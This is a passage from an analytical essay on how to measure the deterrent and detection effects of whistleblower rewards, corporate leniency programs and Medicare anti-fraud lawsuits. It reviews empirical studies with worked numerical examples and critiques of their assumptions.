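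The study also leaves out every report that did not end in an enforcement action, as the researchers point out. It therefore can't show whether whistleblowers lead to enforcement actions that would not otherwise have happened. If whistleblowers turn some investigations that would have failed into cases with small penalties, those cases lower the average penalty for the whistleblower group. The results are good evidence that whistleblowers are involved in more severe cases and moderate evidence that they help make those cases severe.

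### When an agency searches less because reports arrive

The example assumed that other people expose frauds at the same rate with or without the program. But an agency that receives many tips may search less. Suppose the rate for others falls from 0.10 to 0.05 once the program starts. Credited cases rise from 43 to 50 in 100, because whistleblowers now report frauds that others would have exposed first. But the program does less good, since added cases fall from 21 to 17 and the average fraud lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.9.

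Chang and Harrington (2009), in *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization*, model this for price-fixing cartels. Under a leniency program, the first cartel member to confess and cooperate escapes some or all of its penalty. For a cartel in which nobody confesses, the chance of punishment in each period is:

q × r × s

Here q is the probability that the authority hears about the cartel, r is the share of such cases it pursues, and s is the share of those it wins. Every case takes staff time, so s falls as the caseload grows. The authority chooses r, and Chang and Harrington assume it wants to win as many cases as possible. It can't aim for the fewest cartels, because nobody can observe how many there are and so nobody can reward its staff for reducing them.

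If r stays the same, leniency always reduces the number of cartels in their simulations. When the authority can adjust r, it usually pursues fewer of the cases in which nobody has confessed. The table shows what happens when leniency begins, under three assumptions about how the caseload affects the chance of winning, which the parameter ρ (rho) controls:

| ρ | Other cases pursued | Average life of a cartel, in periods | Industries with a cartel |
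|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 60% → 40% | 33 → 24 | 20.3% → 10.1% |
| 1.5 | 60% → 30% | 12 → 19 | 9.1% → 8.1% |
| 1.7 | 40% → 20% | 13 → 24 | 9.9% → 10.5% |

In the last row, the authority has a busy leniency program and more cartels than before. Fragile cartels no longer form, because their members expect someone to confess when the cartel falls apart. Sturdy cartels rarely fall apart, so they have little to fear from leniency and benefit from the authority's weaker search.

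All the confessions in the model come from cartels that have already collapsed. These cases count toward the authority's total, but they don't shorten the life of any cartel, since each had already ended on its own. A European Commission official raised the same concern about real applicants in 2006.

These results come from simulations, and Chang and Harrington call it an open question whether real authorities behave this way. They do cite signs of strain at the Commission, which granted full or partial leniency in 45 of the 50 cartel cases it decided between 1998 and 2007. A 2007 article described its cartel staff of about 60 as overwhelmed.

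The result may not apply to whistleblowers, who usually bring weaker evidence than a confessing cartel member. Their reports can take up an agency's time or save it. Heese and colleagues found that after appeals-court rulings made False Claims Act suits more rewarding, the Justice Department investigated the average suit in the affected courts for 36.5% longer. They take this as a sign that the suits contained better information, and the share that ended in settlement did rise. But investigators who spend longer on these suits have less time for other work, which the study doesn't track. The SEC describes a fiscal 2025 case in which a whistleblower saved staff significant time by explaining complicated transactions, identifying witnesses and helping prepare subpoenas. If the staff used that time to look for other frauds, the program also deserves credit for what they found.

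### Whether rewards draw reports away from employers

Employers worry that rewards will persuade employees to skip the internal hotline. SEC Commissioner Troy Paredes voted against the agency's whistleblower rules in 2011 partly for this reason. If a firm would have stopped the misconduct after an internal report, an outside report produces a public case but may not end the harm any sooner.

Suppose that in the earlier example, some of the frauds that "end on their own" do so because a firm acts on an internal report. Suppose also that whistleblowers still expose frauds at a rate of 0.15, but some of them would otherwise have told their employer, so e falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The share of frauds that someone publicly exposes then rises from 71% to 83%, but the average fraud lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.9.

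The best evidence against the worry comes from the same appeals-court rulings. Suits rose by 6.9% in the affected courts, and Heese and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. That finding covers only people who sued, because the researchers could not see complaints that never left the firm. Suppose a court receives 100 suits, half of them from people who first told their employer. Larger rewards then lead seven more people to sue. All seven would previously have used only the company hotline, but three or four of them now bypass it. The share who first reported internally is still about 50%, even though employers no longer receive those three or four reports.

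The SEC's old figures on the share of award winners who had first reported internally are also mostly reassuring. The share stayed between about 80% and 85% from 2014 to 2020, then fell to just over 75% in 2021. That might be the start of a decline, but it is only one year's figure.

Reporting internally first can raise an employee's SEC award and excuse a delay, but it leaves the employee without Dodd-Frank's protection in the meantime and may mean a smaller share if another whistleblower reaches the SEC first. There is little direct evidence that rewards have greatly reduced reports to internal hotlines, but the studies so far could easily have missed a modest drop.

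A lost internal report also matters only if the firm would have acted on it. Whistleblowers in the False Claims Act suits said that firms mostly ignored the problem. By their account, firms opened an internal investigation in 6% of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10%. These are one side's allegations, and people whose employers fixed the problem had less reason to sue, so the 6% is probably far below the rate for all internal reports.

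### What an agency could record

An agency could settle much of this by recording a few more facts about each case. When a report arrives, staff could note whether an investigation was already open, what had prompted it and what they already knew. They should do this before the outcome is known, because it is easy to exaggerate a whistleblower's help after a victory. When the case closes, they could list the charges, defendants and evidence that came from the report and estimate how many months it saved. The SEC already makes similar judgments when it sets awards, so most of the extra work would be in cases that end without one.

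The agency would also need to know how long similar frauds last when nobody reports them. Cases from before the program, or from a field it doesn't cover, would be a better comparison than unreported frauds from the same years because, as the example showed, the program also shortens the average life of the frauds that others catch. If the rates in the example were right, the frauds that auditors and journalists exposed would have lasted five years on average before the program and 2.9 years after it began. An agency could look for such a drop if it recorded when each fraud began and ended, although a change in the kinds of fraud people commit could also cause one.

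Reports that an agency sets aside are another source of evidence. One man told the SEC about Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme five times over nine years, and nobody acted. An agency could follow such reports to see how many of the alleged frauds come to light some other way, and when. The reports it sets aside are usually the weakest, so a fairer test would be to choose at random which borderline reports to pursue when it lacks the staff for all of them, leaving out any that allege serious continuing harm. At the rates in the example, and if every report were true, others would expose 32% of the unpursued frauds within five years. By then, another 32% would have ended unnoticed, and 37% would still be running.

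## Telling deterrence apart from detection

Competition authorities have come to rely on leniency programs for confessions, but they are getting fewer. Leniency applications fell by 65% worldwide between 2015 and 2021, according to Linklaters' *Leniency is back*. The pandemic can't explain most of the decline, since applications had already fallen by 42% between 2015 and 2019 (Competition Policy International, 2022).

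Leniency may have deterred so many cartels that few are left to confess, which Competition Policy International's *Leniency Will Remain an Essential Part of...* (2019) calls "the most optimistic possible interpretation." The article adds that applications tend to cluster, because an investigation in one industry prompts a wave of confessions there and then ends. Linklaters describes a common theory that firms confess less because their customers are now more likely to sue for damages. In that case, cartels could be as common as ever. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to measure something that deterrence and detection affect differently.

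### The timing of discoveries

Better detection increases discoveries immediately because it exposes cartels that already exist. Deterrence stops new cartels from forming, so it reduces discoveries only later, when the authority would have found those cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses this difference to study the 1993 reform of the US leniency program. Before the reform, the Justice Department could choose whether to spare a firm that confessed (Sauvagnat, 2010, *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*). Afterwards, the first firm to confess before an investigation began automatically received full amnesty.

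A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Suppose 30 cartels form each year. In any year, each active cartel has a 10% chance of discovery and a 10% chance of collapsing unnoticed. About 150 cartels are then active at a time, and the authority discovers 15 a year. A reform could change the number of discoveries in several ways:

| Effect of the reform | Before | First year | Fifth year | Long run |
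|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection doubles, as many cartels form | 15 | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Detection doubles, half as many form | 15 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Detection is unchanged, half as many form | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Detection doubles for three years only, as many form | 15 | 30 | 12 | 15 |

If F is the number of cartels that form each year, and d and b are again the yearly chances of discovery and collapse, then:

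long-run discoveries = F × d ÷ (d + b)

A lasting rise in d always increases the detection likelihood, σ = d ÷ (d + b). So if detection improves permanently and as many cartels form as before, discoveries jump and then settle above their old level. They can settle below it only if fewer cartels form. Miller therefore treats an immediate jump as a sign of better detection and a later fall below the old level as a sign of deterrence.

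Miller applied the model to all the Justice Department's cartel indictments and informations (charges filed without a grand jury) from 1985 to 2005. The test results were consistent with the reform having improved both detection and deterrence. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) describes cartel discoveries in Miller's data as falling back to their earlier level, not below it. Even a return to that level would suggest some deterrence if detection remained better than before the reform. In the example, discoveries would return to 15 a year only if the number of new cartels fell by a quarter, from 30 to 22.5.

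The argument fails if detection improved only briefly. A three-year burst of detection uses up the stock of existing cartels, so discoveries then fall below their previous level for several years even if the reform deterred nobody. A new leniency program could easily cause such a burst. Zhou and Gartner's *Delays in Leniency Application* found that firms in Europe often apply long after their cartel has collapsed, so a new program may attract a backlog of old cases. Miller's data help address this problem because they continue for about 12 years after the reform, by which time most of the dip after a short burst would have disappeared.

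Other changes at about the same time could also have deterred cartels. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and new sentencing guidelines allowed much higher fines from 1991. Higher fines alone would reduce the number of cartels without causing a jump in discoveries, so the jump is better evidence about leniency than the later decline is.

Miller's test would be harder to apply to the SEC's whistleblower program, which started more gradually. Reports to the SEC rose steadily over the program's first ten years, according to Chicago Booth. If detection also improved gradually while deterrence grew, the two effects could cancel out each year, leaving neither a jump nor a fall in detected cases.

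### How long discovered cartels had lasted

The ages of discovered cartels provide another test. *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) models a population of industries in which some cartels are more stable than others. Each member can make a quick profit by undercutting the rest, and a cartel collapses when that profit is worth more than continued collusion. Better detection makes continued collusion less valuable, so the least stable cartels collapse immediately. The cartels that the authority then discovers are the more stable ones, which tend to be older.

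Suppose an authority usually discovers equal numbers of fragile cartels that lasted two years and sturdy ones that lasted eight, so their average duration is five years. If a reform makes all the fragile cartels collapse, the average among discovered cartels rises to eight. Later, as the authority catches the sturdy cartels sooner, the average might fall to six. The reform is working even in the first few years, when the rising average could make the authority look slower at detecting cartels.

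Harrington and Chang also simulated the introduction of a leniency program and found the same short-run rise in average duration, but the long-run average could go up or down. The prediction weakens if an industry's profits stay high or low for long periods, and it could reverse if the cartels closest to collapse were unusually long-lived. When a policy only raises fines, a test of duration is unnecessary in their model, because the chance of discovery stays the same and a fall in discoveries therefore means a proportional fall in cartels.

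Brenner tested the prediction in 2009 with 61 European cartels from 1990 to 2003 and found no clear sign that the EU's 1996 leniency program had deterred cartels. Sauvagnat points out that this program neither limited leniency to the first informant nor offered full leniency, so the result may reflect a weak program. The EU introduced a stronger one in February 2002, too late for Brenner's data to show much of its effect.

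Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, argued that Brenner had mixed up short-run and long-run effects, and separated them by when each of 126 European cartels began. Among cartels that formed before the 1996 program, those that ended before it started had lasted 82 months on average, those that ended under it 101 months, and those that ended under the 2002 program 190 months. Cartels that formed after the 2002 program began lasted only 31 months. Zhou attributes the rise in duration to better detection and the later fall to deterrence.

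However, a similar pattern would appear if leniency had no effect. A cartel that formed before July 1996 and ended after February 2002 must have lasted at least 67 months. Suppose cartels form at a steady rate, last 82 months on average and have the same chance of ending each month, whatever the policy. The cartels that survived this period would have been about 82 months old, on average, when it began. After another 67 months, they would have lasted only about 31 more, because the sample includes only cartels that ended by April 2008. The total is 180 months, close to the 190 that Zhou found.

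The short lives of the newest cartels have a similar explanation. None could have lasted more than 73 months and still been in the sample. Zhou acknowledges that there are too few of these cartels, only five, to estimate a long-run effect and uses US data for that. Zhou's main regression adjusts for economic growth, industry and other factors, but it doesn't solve the problem because it still classifies each cartel by the policy in force when it ended. A fairer test would compare cartels of the same age just before and just after the reform.

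### Warning signs in company accounts

Fraud can leave signs in a company's accounts even if nobody catches it. Berger and Lee used those signs to measure whether the SEC's whistleblower program deterred accounting fraud. Their measure was the F-score, a formula Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. It combines information about a firm's performance, its outside financing and its accruals, which are amounts it has recorded before the cash changes hands. A higher score means the accounts are more likely to be misstated.

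The study compares firms that first faced whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank with firms that already faced them under state laws because a pension fund held their shares. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had such laws. The sample covers more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014.

Suppose the average score of the newly exposed firms falls from 100 to 90 after 2011, while the other firms' average rises from 100 to 107. The estimated effect is a 17-point fall. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis, cancels out.

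Berger and Lee found that the probability of fraud, as measured by the F-score, fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed firms relative to the others, depending on the model. They also found that exposure to the earlier state laws reduced this probability by 11.5%, with a larger effect where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives. If the F-score measured fraud accurately, adding the federal program would have a deterrence rate, ω, of 0.12–0.22 at the newly exposed firms.

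*Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the research, put the effect of the state laws at 7%. The newer figures should replace that one, but the difference shows that the size of the effect depends on the data and method.

### Whether the score measures hidden fraud

Dechow and colleagues built the F-score from detected cases. If hidden frauds look different in the accounts, the score could miss them. Lee acknowledges this and argues that the score would be useful even if it measured only detected fraud. Whistleblower programs should make detection more likely, so if detected fraud falls, actual fraud must have fallen even more. For example, if detected fraud fell by 17% while detection became 20% more likely, actual fraud would have fallen by 31%.

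That argument would work for a count of current cases, but not for the F-score, whose formula comes from older cases and doesn't change when regulators get better at catching fraud. The score measures how much a firm's accounts resemble those of firms caught in the past. A fall in the score could mean less fraud, or that the remaining fraud looks less like the old cases. For instance, managers who fear whistleblowers might switch to schemes that fewer colleagues need to know about, which might affect the accounts differently.

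Honest firms can also change their scores. Lee reports that the formula identifies 70% of firms that misstated their accounts. Suppose 10% of firms commit fraud and the formula also wrongly flags 30% of honest firms. Among 1,000 firms, it would flag 70 dishonest firms and 270 honest ones. If the number of flagged firms then fell by 17%, from 340 to 282, the 58 firms no longer flagged could all be honest.

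Such firms might have taken fewer business risks, as Lee recognizes, or made fewer innocent accounting mistakes. Berger and Lee expect honest managers to respond to the program by tightening internal controls, which should reduce mistakes as well as fraud. Investors would benefit from more accurate accounts, but fewer mistakes would not mean that fraud had fallen by 17%.

Two of Lee's other results support the deterrence explanation. The fall in scores under the state laws came mainly from revenue and accruals, and improperly recorded revenue is the most common kind of accounting misstatement. State laws that covered only Medicaid fraud had no effect on the scores. Pension funds in those states also chose which shares to buy, but their ownership did not expose a company to whistleblower suits over its accounts. If the funds had picked companies whose accounts were already improving, scores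 should have fallen under those laws too.

The state laws could deter fraud only if managers realized that a pension fund's shareholding exposed them to whistleblower suits. Managers would be more likely to notice a large shareholding than a small one, but Lee found that larger shareholdings had no additional effect. Lee concludes that exposure matters more than the size of the shareholding. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if something other than the threat of whistleblowing had improved the scores.

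Berger and Lee also estimate how much fraud the program prevents. They multiply 17%, the midpoint of their range, by an estimate from an earlier draft of the Andersen study that 11.2% of large companies commit fraud, and conclude that the program prevents fraud at 1.9% of large companies. With the published Andersen estimate of 10%, the result would be 1.7%. Both calculations assume that a 17% fall in the score means 17% fewer frauds. They also apply the effect on newly exposed firms to every large company, including those already subject to state whistleblower laws, which the federal program presumably affected less.

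The study is good evidence that whistleblower rewards changed how companies prepared their accounts, and moderate evidence that they reduced fraud. A stronger test would check the original records of a random sample of companies before and after a new law, since a thorough search could find frauds that don't affect the score.

### Simulating the harm that cartel law prevents

Studies of timing and accounting scores estimate the effect of a change in the rules. Davies and colleagues tried to estimate how much harm cartel law prevents altogether. They needed to know what cartels would look like without the law, and used 390 cartels from times and places where cartels were legal. They compared these with 1,107 illegal cartels that authorities had discovered, and divided both groups by overcharge, the part of the price that exists only because of the cartel:

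| Overcharge | Share of legal cartels | Share of legal cartels' harm | Frequency among illegal cartels, relative to legal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6.4% | 23.8% | 0.2% | 0.53 |
| 6.4–40% | 41.5% | 14.4% | 1.55 |
| Over 40% | 34.7% | 85.4% | 0.67 |

Cartels with the highest overcharges do most of the harm, but they are underrepresented among the illegal cartels that authorities discover. Relative to cartels with mid-range overcharges, they are only 43% as common there as they are among legal cartels (0.67 ÷ 1.55). The missing cartels either never formed or escaped detection.

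Davies and colleagues assume that authorities are at least as likely to detect cartels with high overcharges as those with moderate ones, because high prices make customers suspicious and give members more reason to cheat and confess. If so, better hiding can't explain why so few high-overcharge cartels are detected, and the law must have deterred at least 57% of cartels of this kind. High-overcharge cartels would do 85% of all the harm if there were no law, so the law prevents at least 48% of potential harm, even if it deters no cartels with moderate overcharges.

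To go beyond this minimum, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked a detection likelihood, σ, between 0.10 and 0.33, the range found in 25 earlier studies. It picked the deterrence rate, ω, from between 0.1 and 0.9, because there was little evidence to narrow it down. They assumed in the main version that authorities with high detection also have high deterrence, but dropping this assumption made little difference. The results were:

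| | Median share of potential harm | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterred | 69% | 53–84% |
| Undetected | 24% | 11–40% |
| Detected | 7% | 5–7% |

The study's best estimate is that cartel law deters about two-thirds of potential harm, and at least half on cautious assumptions. Deterred harm was at least seven times detected harm in 95% of the simulations, and undetected harm was at least twice detected harm.

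### How much the simulation depends on its assumptions

The estimate of deterrence depends heavily on the assumption that high-overcharge cartels are no harder to detect than moderate ones. If they were 43% as likely to be caught, the difference in detection alone could explain why so few appear in the records. This is possible because the members of a very profitable cartel have more to lose and more money to spend on concealment. When Davies and colleagues dropped the assumption, the median share of harm deterred hardly changed, at 68%, but the lower end of the range fell from 53% to 24%. Undetected harm could then be as much as 67% of the total.

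Legal cartels may also be a poor guide to what would happen today without the law, because many come from other periods and regions. In earlier work, Bos and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but not for unrecorded ones.

The finding that undetected harm is at least twice detected harm follows largely from the choice of σ. If all cartels did equal harm, the ratio of undetected to detected harm would be:

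(1 − σ) ÷ σ

At the highest value allowed, 0.33, the ratio of harm from cartels that were never caught to harm from the others is already about 2. This result describes a single year, and the ratio could be much lower over a cartel's whole life. In the earlier example of a cartel that lasts six years, σ was 0.62, so the ratio would be only 0.6.

The two-thirds estimate, even if it is right, measures the effect of all cartel law, including fines and ordinary investigations. It can't show how much of the deterrence comes from leniency, and applying it to whistleblower programs for other kinds of misconduct would be a mistake.

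### Asking lawyers and companies about abandoned cartels

Surveys can count deterred cartels more directly, since lawyers and managers may know of plans that companies dropped. Davies and colleagues cite two surveys for the British competition authority. Deloitte's 2007 survey implied that the law deterred at least five cartels for each one the authority detected. A larger survey by London Economics in 2011 implied 28 deterred cartels for each one detected.

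These figures are called deterrence multipliers. If m is the multiplier, the equation for detected cases gives:

ω = mσ ÷ (1 + mσ)

If the authority detects 20% of the cartels that form, a multiplier of 5 means the law deters 50% of potential cartels, and a multiplier of 28 means it deters 85%. These estimates are far apart even though the two surveys were done in the same country only four years apart. The surveys also measure the number of cartels deterred rather than the harm prevented, so the totals could include many small schemes that a lawyer quickly talked a client out of.

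Davies and colleagues distrust survey answers to hypothetical questions and did not use them in the simulation. They note that the midpoints of their ranges, 0.5 for ω and 0.215 for σ, imply a multiplier of about 5, which matches the Deloitte survey. The match is weak confirmation, because 0.5 is just the middle of a range they made wide for lack of evidence.

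## Measuring deterrence directly in Medicare billing

Nobody records the cartels that companies decide not to form, but Medicare billing provides something closer to such a record for fraud. Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people over 65 and people with disabilities, pays doctors and hospitals only when they submit a claim describing the patient and the treatment, and it keeps the claims. If whistleblowers accuse hospitals of billing for needless overnight stays, a researcher can count those stays before and after the lawsuit, including at hospitals that nobody sued.

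Researchers can estimate deterrence without knowing which claims were fraudulent, which is useful because so many cases settle. Suppose hospitals bill for 1,000 overnight stays a month before a suit and 600 afterwards, while similar treatments hold steady. The suit apparently prevented 400 stays a month, whether or not anyone could prove which were needless. Some of those 400 patients may have needed to stay, but a count of stays can't show how many.

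Leder-Luis used claims from 1999 to 2016 to estimate that four groups of large whistleblower cases saved Medicare $18.9 billion over five years, about ten times the amount of the settlements.

### Estimating what Medicare would have spent

To calculate savings, Leder-Luis needed to know what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. A single comparison treatment rarely works, because spending on few treatments grows in quite the same way as spending on the suspect one. A synthetic control blends several comparison treatments, weighted so that their combined spending matches spending on the suspect treatment before the suit.

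Suppose monthly spending on a suspect treatment doubled from $10 million to $20 million before a suit, while spending on treatment A rose from $8 million to $16 million and spending on treatment B rose from $16 million to $32 million. A blend of three-quarters A and one-quarter B also goes from $10 million to $20 million. If A reaches $20 million and B reaches $40 million after the suit, the blend predicts $25 million for the suspect treatment. If actual spending is only $12 million, the suit is saving $13 million a month.

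Fraudulent billing can grow so fast that no honest treatment matches it in the same years. Leder-Luis therefore developed a staggered version, which also uses treatments that grew in a similar way at other times:

1. Take monthly spending on the kind of care that the whistleblower called fraudulent, and mark the month of the first suit.
2. Slide each comparison treatment forward or backward in time until its growth best matches the suspect treatment's growth before that month.
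3. Choose weights that make the blend of shifted treatments match as closely as possible.
4. Follow the blend for five years after the suit and subtract actual spending, month by month.
5. If providers switched to a substitute treatment, subtract the extra spending on that.

Leder-Luis discounts the savings by 10% a year, so a dollar saved five years after the suit counts as 62 cents. Any savings after five years count as zero.

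The method assumes that spending on the suspect treatment would have kept following the same path as the blend. It can't correct for an event that affects only the suspect treatment, such as a change in how Medicare pays for it.

### The four cases

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Five-year savings | Savings per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated outlier payments | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
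| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Needless hospital stays for kyphoplasty | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |

Outlier payments are extra money that Medicare gives hospitals for unusually expensive patients. Whistleblowers accused Tenet, a large for-profit hospital chain, of manipulating its figures to collect more outlier payments. Tenet paid $788 million, and other hospitals settled similar allegations.

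In the Botox case, whistleblowers said the manufacturer, Allergan, had promoted the drug for headaches and told doctors to bill under the code for an approved use. Spending on Botox afterwards was slightly higher than the blend predicted. About two months after the settlement, the US drug regulator approved Botox for migraines, which made much of the disputed use legitimate.

Kyphoplasty repairs a cracked vertebra with bone cement. Surgeons can safely do it without admitting the patient overnight, but hospitals earned $6,000–11,000 for an inpatient stay and $500–2,000 for outpatient treatment. After the first suit, inpatient spending fell $539 million below the prediction and outpatient spending rose $258 million above it, for the net reduction of $281 million shown in the table. Leder-Luis found no evidence that the switch to outpatient treatment harmed patients.

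The last case concerned hospitals that admitted emergency patients they could have treated or observed without an admission. Leder-Luis compared the 135 accused hospitals with random groups of hospitals in states where nobody had faced such a suit. The accused hospitals' outpatient spending also fell slightly overall, so they don't seem to have simply moved the same bills to another category.

### How much depends on one case

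About 92% of the $18.9 billion comes from outlier payments. The other three cases together saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of $987 million, or $1.50 per settlement dollar, compared with $10 for all four cases. Leder-Luis also reports an average ratio of 6.8 that weights the four cases equally, but the outlier-payment case raises that figure too.

The four cases also cover only about 7% of health care whistleblower settlements. *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers* (Leder-Luis, 2019), an earlier version of the study, lists the largest missing categories. The biggest by far was the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, with $14.4 billion in settlements, which the study left out because Medicare's prescription data began too late. The study's only similar case, Botox, saved nothing. Botox may be unusual because of its later approval, but it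 would be a mistake to assume that the drug settlements also saved ten times their value.

Leder-Luis tried other assumptions about what would have happened without the suits:

| Assumed spending without the suits | Total savings |
|---|---|
| Stays flat | $5.6 billion |
| Keeps rising in a straight line | $13.7 billion |
| Follows the blend (main estimate) | $18.9 billion |
| Follows the blend, after removing changes common to all treatments in a given month | $27.6 billion |

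The savings are large in every row, but more than two-thirds of the main estimate depends on growth that had not yet happened when the whistleblowers sued. In the outlier case, that growth comes mostly from a single comparison, extra payments to hospitals that treat many poor patients, which make up 84% of the blend in the 2019 version. Leder-Luis considers these payments a good match because they and outlier payments are both added to the normal hospital payment, and because whistleblowers later sued over the extra payments too.

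To test whether the results could be due to chance, Leder-Luis repeated the calculation as if each comparison treatment had been the one in the lawsuit. The real savings on outlier payments exceeded the results for all five comparisons, but this would happen about one time in six even if the suit had no effect. The evidence is stronger for unnecessary admissions, where the savings at the five largest of seven defendants exceeded at least 93 of 100 such comparison results.

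### Medicare's own change to the outlier formula

All four rows of the table above also assume that the lawsuits caused the whole fall in spending. For outlier payments, *Turbocharging Profits?* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024) describes a serious rival explanation in detail.

Medicare couldn't observe what a patient's treatment cost the hospital, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the hospital's list price by the hospital's past ratio of costs to list prices. That ratio was usually three or four years out of date. Suppose a treatment costs a hospital $30,000, its list price is $60,000, and the old ratio is 0.5. Medicare correctly estimates the cost at $30,000. If the hospital doubles its list price, Medicare's estimate doubles to $60,000, although the treatment still costs $30,000. Medicare paid 80% of costs above a threshold, so with a threshold of $30,000 the hospital would collect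 an extra $24,000.

Medicare closed this loophole in August and October 2003 by using more recent ratios and allowing itself to recalculate payments later. Gupta and colleagues show that outlier payments dropped suddenly in 2004. The order of events makes it hard to give the whistleblowers all the credit:

- October 2002: a financial analyst reveals how heavily Tenet relies on outlier payments.
- November 2002: a whistleblower sues Tenet.
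- December 2002: Medicare issues a memorandum on outlier payments, according to FindLaw's *In the Wake of the Tenet Investigation, CMS Issues Program Memorandum*.
- August and October 2003: Medicare changes the rules.
- December 2004: the first hospital company settles.
- June 2006: Tenet settles.

Leder-Luis says that the old formula applied before 2004 but makes no separate adjustment for the change. He notes in the 2019 version that settlements can prompt Medicare to change its rules, and such a change would be part of a suit's effect. But here the first settlement came more than a year after the new rules. The suit itself could still have prompted them, since the government learns of a qui tam suit as soon as someone files it.

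The whistleblower arguably deserves part of the credit. Medicare had noticed for years that outlier payments were over target, but according to Gupta and colleagues it had not connected this with rising list prices, so somebody had to expose the scheme. The analyst did so first, though Leder-Luis suggests the timing may mean someone had leaked the whistleblower's case to investors. If the analyst worked independently, the scandal would have broken that autumn without any lawsuit, and Medicare would probably have closed the loophole at about the same time.

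In that case, the suits could account for savings in only roughly ten of the estimate's 60 months, those between the first filing and the new rules. Spending might not have kept rising for five years anyway, because Medicare had already tripled the threshold for outlier payments between late 1998 and late 2002 to hold those payments down. The $17.5 billion is therefore better evidence of what Medicare saved when the scheme ended than of what the whistleblowers saved. A separate estimate for the months before August 2003 would help, because the new rules couldn't have caused a fall that came before them, although the analyst's report still could have.

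Gupta and colleagues found that nonprofit hospitals spent much of their windfall from these payments on running the hospital, and that death rates there fell modestly. For-profit hospitals moved essentially all of it off their books, with no change in death rates, and Tenet sharply raised its top executives' pay. Ending the payments saved Medicare the same amount per dollar at both types of hospital, but may have left patients at the nonprofits worse off.

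### Whether the suits cover their costs

Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent at most $108.5 million on health care whistleblower suits in 2018. Private legal costs might add about $109 million, a rough figure based on twice the median cost of a malpractice suit. Leder-Luis concludes that the four cases have more than paid for the government's costs over the life of the program.

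At $108.5 million a year, those costs would total about $3.5 billion from 1986 to 2018. The full $18.9 billion in savings easily covers that, but the $1.5 billion from the other three cases does not. The real costs were probably well below $3.5 billion, because there were far fewer suits in the early years. Hundreds of other successful suits may also have produced savings. The program may well pay for itself, but without the outlier case the study can't show this from savings alone.

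Leder-Luis did not measure how much hospitals spend to avoid whistleblower lawsuits. Shi (2021) measured hospitals' compliance spending in response to Medicare's audits of admissions. Most of the savings from the audits came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and hospitals spent $216 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. If the ratio is similar for whistleblower lawsuits, compliance costs would equal about a fifth of the savings.

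Leder-Luis did not try to compare having the False Claims Act with having no such law, and this method could not do so because whistleblowers can also sue over the comparison treatments. If the threat of suits kept all fraudulent billing 20% lower than it would otherwise be, spending on both the suspect treatment and the comparisons would already include that reduction, so comparing them would not reveal it.

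### Suits against ambulance companies

Eliason, League, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025) found a very different result for ambulance rides, which they summarize in Microeconomic Insights' *Ambulance Taxis*. Medicare pays for an ambulance to take patients to dialysis, a regular treatment for kidney failure, only if they are too ill to travel safely any other way. Some companies billed for patients who could have taken a car or a bus. In *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, a presentation to US health officials, Leder-Luis (2026) says that a round trip cost Medicare about $500 and that some companies paid patients to ride. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on ambulance rides for dialysis patients from 2003 to 2017.

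The government tried three remedies at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare areas where each had begun with areas where it had not:

| Remedy | Extent | Effect on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Civil lawsuits | 26 cases in 18 court districts | None measurable |
| Criminal prosecutions | 43 cases in 16 court districts | About 20% lower |
| Prior approval | Began in three states in 2014, then spread | 68% lower |

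Under prior approval, a company had to send Medicare proof that the patient needed an ambulance before it could be paid. After this requirement began, patients did not miss more dialysis, go to the hospital more often or die at a higher rate, which suggests that most of the rides that stopped had been unnecessary.

According to the researchers, civil suits failed because companies had little chance of paying a penalty. Only about 100 of some 3,000 companies faced prosecution, and those that lost often paid less than half of what they owed. Suppose a company makes $1 million from false claims and, if caught, is ordered to pay triple damages of $3 million but pays only half. With a 1-in-30 chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is only $50,000. Some owners closed their companies to avoid paying, and some of these reopened under a relative's name. A prison sentence doesn't depend on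 how much money the owner has, which could explain why criminal cases worked better.

Prior approval is also cheap. Eliason and colleagues estimate that a national program starting in 2003 would have saved $4.8 billion at a cost of less than $30 million a year. The government spent about $6.5 million on the civil suits, which did not deter other companies.

The ambulance study compares remedies regardless of who first reported the fraud, so it doesn't show that whistleblowers are useless in this market. With only 26 civil cases, it could have missed a small effect. But it shows that a suit can succeed in court without changing how anyone else behaves. As in the outlier case, payments fell most sharply after Medicare changed its rules. A whistleblower who explains a scheme to the people who write those rules might therefore save more than one who wins a large settlement, but those savings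 would not appear in a study of lawsuits.

### A closer look at hospital admissions

Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, reexamined unnecessary admissions with better data. They studied suits against eight hospital systems with 205 hospitals, which paid $476 million in settlements between 2005 and 2017. They looked at whether the hospital admitted the patient in each of 238 million emergency visits, rather than at total spending. They compared the sued hospitals, before and after the suits, with hospitals that had followed similar trends but faced no suit.

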